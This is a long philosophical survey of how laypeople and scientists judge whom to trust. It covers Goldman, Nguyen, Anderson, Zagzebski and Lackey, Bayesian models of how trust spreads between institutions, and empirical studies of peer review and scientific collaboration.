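Endorsement transfers trust. A parent who trusts a medical school has a reason to trust a graduate she has never met, and one who trusts a national academy has a reason to trust a health agency whose guideline the academy endorses. How much trust is justified depends on how reliable the endorser is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the parent is 90% sure the licensing board is strict. She thinks 95% of the doctors a strict board licenses are competent, but only 50% of those a lax board licenses. Her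 confidence in an unknown licensed doctor is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 90%. If a newspaper reports that the board has been selling licenses and she becomes only 30% sure it is strict, her confidence in the same doctor falls to about 64%. This is positive spillover, and it is reasonable even though the doctor has done nothing wrong. She should lose less confidence in a doctor who has treated her family well for years, because she has other evidence about that doctor.

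A novice who relies on an endorsement must also judge the certifier. Goldman thinks novices can solve this problem when they can see for themselves that some experts succeed. They may then also trust the people those experts train or recommend, though he notes that some experts pass on their skills better than others and some set stricter standards for their trainees. Endorsement fails more seriously when the whole profession shares an error. A guild of astrologers could examine its apprentices as strictly as any medical board, but its certificates would show only that the apprentices had learned astrology. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite the profession's high regard for credentials.

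### Interests and past record

A novice who knows only that one expert has a reason to mislead and another has none can reasonably trust the second more. Interests can also distort honest people's judgment, and novices can often find out about them fairly easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses that nonprofit organisations paid for, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. These figures don't prove that the companies' analysts were biased, since companies might mainly fund analyses of drugs they expect to do well, but a reader choosing between two reports still has reason to consider who paid for them.

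Comparing two experts' interests and biases doesn't help a novice choose between them when both have something to gain, which is common in court, or when their whole field shares a bias. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, and a field that excludes people with certain backgrounds may never look for some kinds of evidence. A novice who compares two members of such a field will find no difference, and any others she consults in the field will have the same bias.

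Goldman thinks that an expert's record may be the best evidence of the five. A novice can sometimes check it without expert knowledge, because some statements that only experts can judge today will be easy for anybody to judge later. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see. Someone who gets many such predictions right must have some knowledge or method that others lack. Lucky guesses are unlikely when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and the patient recovers faster than untreated patients do.

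Novices can seldom check an expert's record, however, and a juror has no opportunity to do so. Some advice also leaves no visible record. If the parent's child has the vaccine at twelve months and never catches measles, that is weak evidence that twelve months was the best age, because the child might not have caught measles anyway. Only someone who compared many children could tell, and the parent would have to take that person's word for it.

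### When it takes an expert to recognise one

In some subjects, an outsider may have nothing to check. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject "obvious" if its experts produce results that an average adult can judge. Planes rarely crash, so an outsider has reason to trust aeronautical engineering as a whole, and therefore the licences it gives its engineers. A subject is "subtle" if only its experts can judge the results. Nguyen, for example, cannot tell a good proof in number theory from gibberish. But outsiders may be able to judge a subtle subject indirectly if it is linked to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work, so people can trust the physicists too. A "cognitive island" is a subtle subject with no such link.

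Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, and he mentions philosophy and macroeconomics as possibilities. The philosopher Elijah Millgram goes further and argues that every academic discipline is at least subtle. When a university hires, the dean has to rely on the department. The department often counts a candidate's publications in reviewed journals instead of judging the work, which leaves the decision to specialists in a still narrower field. Nguyen suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was a near-island, or "cognitive swamp", because outsiders found it very hard to check. Vaccination is not an island, since people can count measles cases, but a single dispute within immunology may look like one to the parent.

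The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that nobody can use moral experts, because only people who don't need their advice can recognise them. Nguyen replies that people are rarely either complete experts or complete novices. Someone may reason as well as a friend but more slowly, and so rely on the friend when a decision is urgent. Someone who knows that he misjudges racial matters may rely on a friend whose judgment has proved good on other moral questions. A student even has good reason to think that his adviser knows more if the adviser keeps producing arguments that the student, on reflection, finds better than his own.

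On an island, however, people can judge experts only by using the same abilities that they want the experts to correct. A person with a mistaken view finds advisers who share it sensible, and so trusts them. Their agreement makes the person surer of the view, and surer that people who reject it are incompetent. The advisers the person chooses next may be more extreme. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. A partisan broadcaster can create a different kind of echo chamber by teaching its audience to distrust everyone else, but a runaway echo chamber can form without anyone being lazy or malicious. Good judgment can grow in the same way, so the outcome depends largely on whether the person was roughly right to begin with. Following the majority of experts does not help, since the person would first have to know who the experts are.

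One remedy would be to stop filtering sources and listen to everyone. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this led people towards the truth only if those who were more confident were also more often right, an assumption Nguyen calls "wildly implausible". Without it, listening to everyone spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on islands. People who disagree about an island's subject will also disagree about who its experts are, so no institution can license experts whom both sides accept.

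### Anderson's tests for ordinary citizens

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful about subjects on which scientists do agree. She argues that a citizen with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to believe without judging the science. The citizen first asks whether a person has the relevant expertise. Anderson ranks people in eight steps, from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field, and she thinks their testimony deserves much more weight once they publish regularly in the field. The citizen then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, past fraud, or misuse of quotations and statistics, and checks whether the person answers criticism or avoids peer review and keeps repeating claims that others have refuted. Finally, the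 citizen checks whether trustworthy experts agree, using surveys of the literature, surveys of experts, and statements by bodies such as national academies. If they don't agree yet, Anderson advises suspending judgment.

She tries these tests on global warming, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. One survey found that 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A rival petition claimed 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 of the signers said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

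Anderson herself raises the first objection, that many people don't use these tests. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought news of global warming was exaggerated rose from 30% in 2006 to 48% in 2010. Anderson blames news reports that give both sides equal space, the tendency of Republicans and Democrats to live apart, and people's habit of judging experts by their own values. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, participants judged whether authors with strong academic credentials were trustworthy experts. When the authors warned of a high risk from global warming, 89% of the participants who favoured equality and collective action said yes, but only 23% of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism did. When the authors described the risk as low, the figures were 51% and 86%. Participants could all see the credentials but seem to have given them less weight when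 the expert's conclusion was unwelcome.

People can also fake the signs that Anderson tells citizens to look for. The petition's organisers sent out a report that looked like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with an invented volume number and date. In *Hostile Epistemology* (2023), Nguyen argues that people with limited time have to use shortcuts, and that hostile actors can always exploit the gap between a shortcut and the ideal it stands for. Anderson's test of whether someone answers criticism has such a gap. Her example is a person who denies that any fossils link one species to another. If a fossil expert lists a series of early whales and the person repeats the denial, a layperson can see that something is wrong. If the person replies, falsely, that two of the whales were reptiles, the reply looks like a rational answer and passes the test.

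Anderson's tests also rely mostly on endorsement. Degrees, publications in reviewed journals, prizes and academy memberships all show what scientific institutions think of a person. A citizen who trusts those institutions can use the tests to identify a climate scientist, but one who thinks the whole field is corrupt will take the same evidence to show only who belongs to it. The sources citizens use for checking can also mislead them. Boaz Miller and Isaac Record pointed out in 2013 that search engines filter information in ways users cannot see, so users cannot tell whether their results are biased or incomplete.

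Andrew Buzzell and Regina Rini (2023) criticise people who withhold trust from others and try to research everything themselves, which they call epistemic superheroism. This criticism applies less to Anderson, who asks citizens only to find out whom to trust. Her advice to suspend judgment is a bigger problem for the parent. If experts disagreed about the best age for the vaccine, a parent who put off deciding would in effect have chosen to wait. Her tests seem to work well on settled scientific questions for people who already have some trust in scientific institutions, but much less well for people who have lost it.

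### Does an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

Suppose the parent has decided that the family doctor is the authority but still feels uneasy about the vaccine because a cousin's child had a fever after it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that the parent should not treat the doctor's advice as strong evidence to weigh against the cousin's story, as most people would. In her view, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, an authority's belief is a "preemptive" reason, one that replaces the person's other reasons. The person still has those reasons but no longer counts them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, retells Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without also considering being in a hurry or the cost of a ticket. Someone may treat another person as an authority in this way if she judges,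 as carefully as she can, that believing what the authority believes is more likely to give her true beliefs than working things out alone, or that the resulting belief is more likely to survive her own careful reflection.

The main argument for this view is that always deferring to a more reliable authority makes a person right more often than deferring only some of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the parent, judging independently, on 60%. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the doctor will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A parent who always defers will be right 90% of the time. One who follows her own view in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, will be right only 82.5% of the time. Zagzebski also cites an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise.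 People tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62% of flashes. Rats always choose green and are right on 75%.

The argument works only if the parent cannot tell which of the doctor's answers are wrong. Sometimes a person can tell, as in Zagzebski's own example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. In Lackey's example, a churchgoer has carefully judged her pastor to be an authority on morals, and he then tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her reasons on the subject, she has none left for rejecting it, and it is rational for her to believe him. Lackey also objects that Zagzebski's view makes the beliefs of cults and white supremacists rational. Someone raised among white supremacists may honestly judge that the group's beliefs will survive her reflection, because the group shaped the beliefs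 she reflects with. This is close to Nguyen's echo chamber, except that on Zagzebski's view the resulting beliefs would be rational.

Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement can lead the person to withdraw her judgment that the speaker is an authority. Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, defends Zagzebski's general view but rejects this reply, because it relies on the person's own reasons, which are supposed to count for nothing. He compares the case to seeing objects that look red and then learning that a red lamp is shining on them. However vividly red they look, their appearance is no longer evidence that they are red, and it cannot be evidence that there is no lamp either.

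Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* uses the same idea to explain why an authority's word should replace other reasons. The parent learns from the doctor's advice that the vaccine is a good idea, and also that someone better at judging the evidence has already taken the parent's own evidence into account. If she adds the cousin's story to the doctor's opinion, she counts the story twice. This applies only if she has no reason to think that she knows something the doctor doesn't, that the doctor's judgment rests on matters outside the doctor's field, or that several answers are equally reasonable. If she knows of an allergy that the doctor doesn't know about, it still counts as a reason.

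Grundmann also says that an expert's opinion replaces only those of a layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's subject. A patient may not use his own medical reasoning against the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, but he can reflect that he would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them, which is evidence of what other doctors think. A reader who knows no biology can use ordinary logic to reject a biologist's theory that contradicts itself. Grundmann considers eight outrageous statements and thinks that people can reject six of them in such ways. In the other two cases, he accepts that a patient whose community is cut off from all other medical opinion might rationally believe that he should take the pills, and that Lackey's churchgoer might rationally believe the pastor if her community were equally isolated.

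Grundmann defends this partly by pointing out that true statements can also seem outrageous. Suppose a game show hides a car behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two that doesn't have the car behind it. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, but switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. People who refuse to believe this would be wrong to trust their feeling that the mathematicians made a mistake. He is right that the feeling is unreliable, particularly about new or technical results. But this doesn't show that we should always ignore a strong feeling that something is false, and the churchgoer seems to have much better reasons than a feeling for thinking that women are the moral equals of men.

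Lackey argued in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. Her later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises another objection to replacing one's reasons, which she also applies to modified versions of that view. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that an abusive examination is normal treatment. A patient who had set aside her own reasons would be poorly protected. Grundmann's limits would let her use what she knows about other doctors or about right and wrong, but an abuser may work hard to keep such knowledge from her. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version of the view, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

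All of this assumes that the person has good grounds for thinking someone is an authority, and Goldman's five kinds of evidence often don't provide them. Grundmann concedes that when the evidence of someone's expertise is weak or second-hand, the person's own reasons still count to some extent, and an outrageous statement can then be a reason to reject the supposed expert. The parent is in this position with the doctor in the online interview, because everything she knows about the doctor comes from the programme.

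## Models of how judging one source changes the judgment of another

A loss of trust can reasonably spread between institutions that rely on the same procedures, and with a few assumptions we can calculate how far. The calculations use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone learns evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

Evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis if the evidence is more likely under that hypothesis than it is overall. Modellers usually treat trust as the probability a person gives to a source being reliable. This is close to institutional trust in the weak sense, and it leaves out any feeling of betrayal.

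### An error at one institution

Suppose, with invented figures, that reliable institutions are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. A university and the health agency both depend on the country's system for checking research. The parent thinks there is a 70% chance that this system is sound. Each institution has a 90% chance of being reliable if the system is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her trust in either one is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%. Then a vaccine result that the university published turns out to be false.

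| | System is sound | System is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the error | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that the university errs | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 14% | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 38% |
| Product of these two | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| Probability after the error | 9.8 ÷ 21.2 = 46% | 11.4 ÷ 21.2 = 54% |

The overall probability of an error was the sum of the two products, 21.2%. A reliable university errs 10% of the time, so trust in the university falls to 0.72 × 0.1 ÷ 0.212, or 34%. Trust in the agency falls by 14 points to 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.3, or 58%, although nobody has found anything wrong with the agency. This positive spillover is reasonable for someone with these beliefs about the system.

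The spillover comes entirely from the common cause, the system both institutions depend on. If the parent thinks that each has a 72% chance of being reliable whether or not the other is, the error still reduces her trust in the university to 34%, but her trust in the agency stays at 72%.

Other beliefs produce negative spillover. Suppose a drug company and a campaign group accuse each other of inventing data, and the parent is sure that exactly one of them is reliable, with a 50% chance for each. If the company then makes an error, her trust in it falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.25), or 17%, so her trust in the campaign group rises to 83%. The gain depends heavily on her certainty that one of them is reliable. If she had started with a 20% chance that neither was reliable and a 40% chance for each being the only reliable one, the same error would have raised her trust in the group from 40% to 59%.

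With the figures used for the university and the agency, good news spreads less than bad news. A correct result would have raised trust in the university only to 82% and trust in the agency to 76%, because the parent already expected the university to be right 79% of the time. Spillover also shrinks when a person knows the other institution well. If the parent had already seen the agency make five statements that proved correct, her trust in it would have been 98%, and the university's error would have lowered it only to 96%.

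Bovens and Hartmann, two philosophers, used the same structure for witnesses in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They call the common cause "super reliability", for example a poor course that several doctors all took. The calculation shows how a loss of trust in one source can reasonably spread to another, but not that people actually reason this way. A parent who trusts the agency less after a university scandal may have thought about the checks the two share, or she may just be angry with experts.

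### Learning about a source from what it claims

The parent often can't find out whether a source has made an error, but she can compare its claims with what she already believes. Suppose two hearers both trust the agency at 72%, and it announces that a vaccine has no serious side effects. Beforehand, one hearer had thought this 20% likely and the other 80%. As before, reliable sources are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50%.

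| | Doubtful hearer | Confident hearer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim before | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that a reliable source would make it | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% |
| Chance that an unreliable source would make it | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of the claim after | 48% | 94% |
| Trust in the agency after | 57% | 79% |

After the claim, the doubtful hearer's trust is 0.72 × 0.26 ÷ (0.72 × 0.26 + 0.28 × 0.5), or 57%. To update their belief in the claim, both hearers use the overall chance that the agency is right, which is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.5, or 78.8%. The doubtful hearer's belief in the claim is then 0.2 × 0.788 ÷ (0.2 × 0.788 + 0.8 × 0.212), or 48%.

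The two hearers trusted the agency equally before the message, and their trust in it now differs by 22 points, while their disagreement about the vaccine has narrowed from 60 points to 46. If they also believe in the common system of the earlier example, the message changes their trust in the university too, to 66% for the doubtful hearer and 75% for the confident one, although the university made no claim.

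The hearers come to disagree more about later claims. Suppose the agency makes further claims on other subjects, and the hearers again start at 20% and 80% belief in each one. After five claims in all, their trust in the agency is 9% and 95%. A sixth claim moves the doubtful hearer only from 20% to 22%, but moves the confident one from 80% to 97%.

In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, a reliable witness never errs and an unreliable one answers at random. A witness's report lowers trust in that witness if the claim's prior probability is lower than the chance that an unreliable witness would make it. For example, if a witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, the claim has a 30% chance of being true, and an unreliable witness would assert it 90% of the time, trust falls to 25% after one report. If independent witnesses then make the same claim, trust in the first one recovers to 35% after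 two reports and 42% after three, and rises slightly above 50% if enough of them agree.

Agreement on something unlikely can be more convincing than agreement on something ordinary, as the book's chapter *Testimony* (2003) explains. Suppose two independent witnesses name the same culprit. Each has a 50% chance of being reliable, and unreliable witnesses pick a suspect at random. With two equally likely suspects, the probability that the person they name is guilty is 90%. With 100 suspects, each of whom had only a 1% chance of being guilty, it is 99%, because two witnesses who were guessing would rarely pick the same suspect.

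Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested the direction of these predictions on 100 people recruited online. Participants imagined economists on a news programme who were certain that the British stock market would crash within six months. On average, participants thought such a crash was 29% likely. Their trust in the first economist fell after they heard the prediction, rose as two more economists agreed, and fell again when they learned that all three had gone to the same school and used the same models. Trust changed little when biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants already thought likely. The researchers didn't measure how often participants thought an unreliable expert would make such a prediction, so they could not test the predicted size of the changes. The experts were also invented, so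 participants had no history with them or strong feelings about them. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, likewise found that people change their view of a source according to how expected its claim is.

An unlikely claim does not always lower trust in its source. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives the example of a witness who has a 75% chance of correctly reporting the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Whichever number he reports had only a 1% chance of winning, yet trust in him stays at 75%, because any other number he could have reported was equally unlikely. Trust falls when a claim is unlikely compared with the alternatives, or improbable "by type", such as a claim to have met a neighbour walking an elephant instead of a dog.

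If a second witness, equally reliable and independent of the first, names a different ticket, each one's probability of having told the truth falls to about 43%. The second witness's statement lowers trust in the first without any common cause. A health agency and a university that contradict each other could both lose public trust in the same way.

McGrew also considers a witness whose brother holds ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her if she doesn't announce it. With McGrew's figures, the probability that the witness is telling the truth falls from 75% to 8% if she announces his ticket and rises to 83% if she announces another. The parent might similarly give extra weight to a drug company that reports a fault in its own product. McGrew objects that Bovens and Hartmann's model is a poor guide to actual people, because almost no real witness is perfect and imperfect ones rarely err at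 random. Her own model is also limited, because its witnesses have to say something, while an agency can keep quiet.

### Does judging sources by their claims work?

Makers of pregnancy tests compare the results with who turned out to be pregnant before selling the tests. The two hearers above can't check their sources this way, so they judge them by their own uncertain beliefs. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call the first method outcome-based updating and the second expectation-based updating, and they simulated how well each works. A simulated hearer received ten reports on one question from a source whose true accuracy ranged from always wrong to always right. Hearers who began with no view on the question and revised their trust after each report ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of hearers who kept their trust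 fixed at about two thirds.

A hearer with little independent knowledge can judge a source only by its consistency, so she can't tell consistent falsehoods from consistent truths. Suppose a hearer who has no view on a question trusts a source at 72%, and the source makes three separate measurements that all give the same answer. Her trust rises to 88%, whether the answer is right or the instrument has the same fault each time. Merdes (2018) concludes that this way of judging sources fails systematically under unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when the hearer's background knowledge is accurate enough. The simulations don't show how much accurate knowledge real people have, which probably varies a lot between topics. For example, a farmer can judge a weather service this way much better than a parent can judge a vaccine agency.

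### Small biases and large differences in trust

In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, the economists Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) model how people judge sources when their own knowledge is slightly biased. People in the model face a long series of questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election, and never learn the true answers. They compare each source's reports with conclusions from their own reasoning and experience. They know this reasoning is often wrong but believe it is unbiased.

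Accuracy in this model is a correlation with the truth, and bias is a correlation with the conservative position once the truth is accounted for. In the long run, a person's trust in a source is the accuracy that she believes it has:

trust = source's accuracy + (person's bias × source's bias) ÷ person's accuracy

In an example with invented figures, two people's own reasoning has an accuracy of only 0.10 and a bias of 0.08, one to the right and the other to the left.

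| Source | Accuracy | Bias | Correlation with the right-leaning person's reasoning | Her trust | The left-leaning person's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right-leaning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Left-leaning | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The right-leaning person knows that even a perfect source would agree with her poor reasoning only slightly, at a correlation of 0.10. She therefore divides each source's correlation with her reasoning by 0.10 to estimate its accuracy, which magnifies small differences. As a result, she trusts the right-leaning source more than the much better neutral one. If each person follows only the source she trusts most, the two disagree widely, even though each has only a small bias and both had access to a good neutral source.

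If people in the model reasoned without bias, they would learn how accurate every source is. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that seeing sources from all sides may not reduce disagreement, and may increase it, because each person still judges every source with the same biased reasoning. In a version where people are unsure how good their own reasoning is, they can become overconfident in it.

The model shows that small biases can produce a large divide over the media, even among people who hear the other side. It cannot show that small biases caused the divide in any actual country, because other causes, such as politicians who attack particular newspapers, could produce the same divide. It describes what people believe after an unlimited number of questions, and it treats each person's bias as fixed. The model requires people to underestimate their own biases, for which Gentzkow and colleagues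 cite psychological evidence. It also requires people's independent reasoning to be poor, which is plausible for global warming but less so for the state of the local roads.

### Scientists who distrust those who disagree

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, show that such divisions may arise even among researchers who can see each other's data and not just each other's conclusions. Their simulated scientists choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that is better, though nobody knows this at first. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. Those who think it is better test it, and everyone sees all the results and updates their beliefs. The scientists are less certain of results from colleagues whose beliefs are further from their own, and a multiplier sets how fast this certainty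 falls with distance. With a multiplier of 2, they ignore results from anyone whose belief is at least 50 percentage points away.

In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, a scientist who is 60% sure of the new treatment tests it ten times, sees seven successes, and becomes 88% sure. A colleague who starts at 30% rises only to 45% because he partly discounts her data. He would have reached 68% if he had accepted it fully. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so he will discount her next result even more.

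When scientists didn't discount, every simulated community reached a consensus, usually the correct one. With discounting, across all the settings tried, 50% of runs ended with a lasting split, 40% with everyone believing the truth and 10% with everyone wrong. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously because they depend on the settings. A run also counts as split if even one scientist permanently dissents. Even when discounting was too weak to cause a lasting split, it made consensus two or three times slower on average.

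This model also contains a kind of trust transfer, in which one colleague's data change a scientist's trust in another colleague. Suppose the multiplier is 2 and a scientist who is 45% sure gives a little weight to the results of a colleague who is about 90% sure. She then learns of a run of failures from a second colleague, who is at 60%, and this brings her down to 35%. The first colleague is now more than 50 points away, so she ignores his results completely, although she has learned nothing new about his work.

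O'Connor and Weatherall's example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors think this tick-borne infection persists after a short course of antibiotics, but most disagree, and each camp distrusts the other's studies. The model shows that such a split could arise among honest researchers who all want to help patients, but it cannot show that the Lyme dispute arose this way. It also makes distrust look more harmful than it often is, because every simulated scientist produces honest data. In a 2015 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, one scientist's results always favoured the worse option, as a company's might, and the others did better if they could learn to give less weight to sources whose results looked implausible.

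### Why trust does not simply chain

Trust is not always transitive, so a parent who trusts a doctor need not trust an allergy clinic that the doctor trusts. The parent may trust the doctor about vaccines but not about clinics. Suppose she is 95% sure of what the doctor tells her about vaccines and thinks half of all allergy clinics are reliable. She believes the doctor would trust 90% of the reliable clinics but also 70% of the unreliable ones, because the doctor has no time to look into them and thinks well of colleagues. Learning that the doctor trusts this clinic raises her trust in it only from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35), or 56%. If she thought the doctor would trust only 10% of unreliable clinics, the same news would raise it to 90%. Her 95% confidence in the doctor about vaccines does not enter either calculation, and the increase is larger in the second because she thinks the doctor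 is better at telling reliable clinics from unreliable ones.

An honest person can still be a poor judge of other people's honesty. *Scaling Networks of Trust* points out that some people seem too naive to lie and also too naive to spot a liar. Even when everyone in a chain is a good judge, small doubts add up along it, as they do in a paper that combines many results. If each link independently has a 90% chance of being safe, a chain of two links has an 81% chance and a chain of three about 73%. A person who relies only on sources she is at least 80% sure of would accept the two-link chain and reject the three-link one.

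In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, the philosopher Alfano suggests that trust is transitive when it works as it should, so if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* adds that few communities meet this ideal and that those that do tend to be small. In a small community, A probably knows C personally and doesn't need B's opinion much.

This matters in computer security because someone who trusts one system may end up exposed to others. *Why isn't trust transitive?* describes how, when A trusts B, B can in effect add to the things A trusts. For example, a health agency might start using a contractor's data without telling the public. A parent who trusts the agency is then exposed to the contractor's errors, even if she has no opinion of the contractor or would distrust it if she had heard of it. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible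 World*, warns that such involuntary chains of trust hide risks from the people who bear them.

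## What the scientific record shows about experts relying on authorities

The calculations so far assume that people judge their sources in a particular way. Scientists leave records of whom they actually rely on, in reference lists, referees' reports and clinical guidelines, and a few philosophers have watched them at work.

### What colleagues check

In 2010 the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht began observing and interviewing an interdisciplinary planetary science group at a Danish university. She later added a molecular biology laboratory with about 35 members. Wagenknecht (2016), in *The Molecular Biology Laboratory*, describes the laboratory as hierarchical, confined to one discipline, and staffed mostly by graduate students and junior researchers.

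Susann Wagenknecht found that scientists rarely accept a colleague's result on trust alone. According to the summary in Rolin (2014), *Susann Wagenknecht's 'Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust'*, they question each other about results, compare new results with what they already know, ask for second opinions, and sometimes watch a colleague work. They seldom check the details of an experiment, because the person who ran it knows more about them than anyone else in the group. For those details they rely on the colleague, on peer review, and on other laboratories repeating important experiments. Trust between two people grows slowly, because the best evidence that someone can be trusted is having worked with them.

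These findings count against Hardwig's claim that scientists trust each other blindly. But the checks mostly test competence. A colleague who knows the field well and invents data could answer questions about the data fluently, and the results would fit what everyone expected. Rolin argues that scientists look for evidence that a colleague is competent but assume the colleague is honest until they have a reason to doubt it, and a mistake is not such a reason. Rolin thinks they are right to do this, because it is morally wrong to doubt a colleague's honesty without grounds. She adds that evidence about character is always incomplete, since character includes how someone would behave in situations that have not come up yet.

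Wagenknecht acknowledged that the first group she observed could show little about how distrust begins, because its members worked well together and published often.

### Partly shared expertise

How well a scientist can check a colleague's work depends on how much of his expertise she shares. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, Wagenknecht (2014) calls dependence opaque when a scientist lacks the expertise to do her colleague's part of the work or to assess it thoroughly. Her dependence is translucent if she has that expertise and relies on him only because she has no time to do the work herself. Many cases fall between the two.

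In the vaccine example, an epidemiologist who knows no laboratory science depends opaquely on the scientist who measured the children's antibodies. Another antibody specialist on the team would depend on him translucently. She can look at the printouts, the notebook and the frozen samples and judge what they show. Jebeile (2018), in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, points out that the specialist therefore doesn't need to rely on her colleague's opinion of his results. She still has to assume that he carried out the measurements properly, so her dependence is translucent rather than transparent.

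Partial expertise also helps, and the benefit adds up when several people work in sequence. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four steps in a project produces a wrong result 10% of the time, and that whoever receives the result sends it back if she spots the error. A receiver with no relevant expertise spots none of the errors, one with some expertise spots 30%, and one with full expertise spots 60%. About 10%, 7% and 4% of the results they accept are wrong, so the chance that all four steps are right is 66% with no expertise, 74% with some and 84% with full expertise.

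Jebeile's example is the Herschel space telescope, which operated from 2009 to 2013. A mission centre on the ground received the raw data from its three instruments and did the first processing. A science centre then corrected and simplified the data, the instrument teams did so again, and astronomers made further corrections before analysing the images. Nobody had the skills for the whole sequence. Jebeile thinks translucent dependence at each step is the best one could hope for, because an error that the next team cannot recognise passes into everything that follows. The risk is greater in a project with a fixed end date, since the teams have less time to go back and correct problems.

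### A Nobel laureate's name

When experts can't check a result or don't have time to, they may use the author's reputation as a sign of its quality. An experiment on peer review, where journal editors ask specialists to judge submitted papers, suggests that experts do this even when they can read the whole paper.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper that two of its authors, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so the university's reputation could not explain any difference in the reviews. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper, 821 researchers accepted, and 534 reports came in. Reviewers knew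 that their reports would be part of a study but not what it was about.

The clearest comparison involves the 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper when their invitations named no author. They then received a manuscript that named either one author or none.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
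| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

At these rates, an editor who rejects a paper only when two reviewers independently recommend rejection would reject it 43% of the time under Inoua's name, 23% with no name, and 5% under Smith's.

Goldman counts an expert's past record as perhaps the best evidence a novice can have, and a famous author's name gives reviewers some evidence about things they can't see, such as how carefully the author prepared the data. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on things they could judge from the manuscript, including whether its subject was worth studying and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. An editor also learns less from favourable reports that rest partly on Smith's name than she would from independent ones, since she already knows who wrote the paper.

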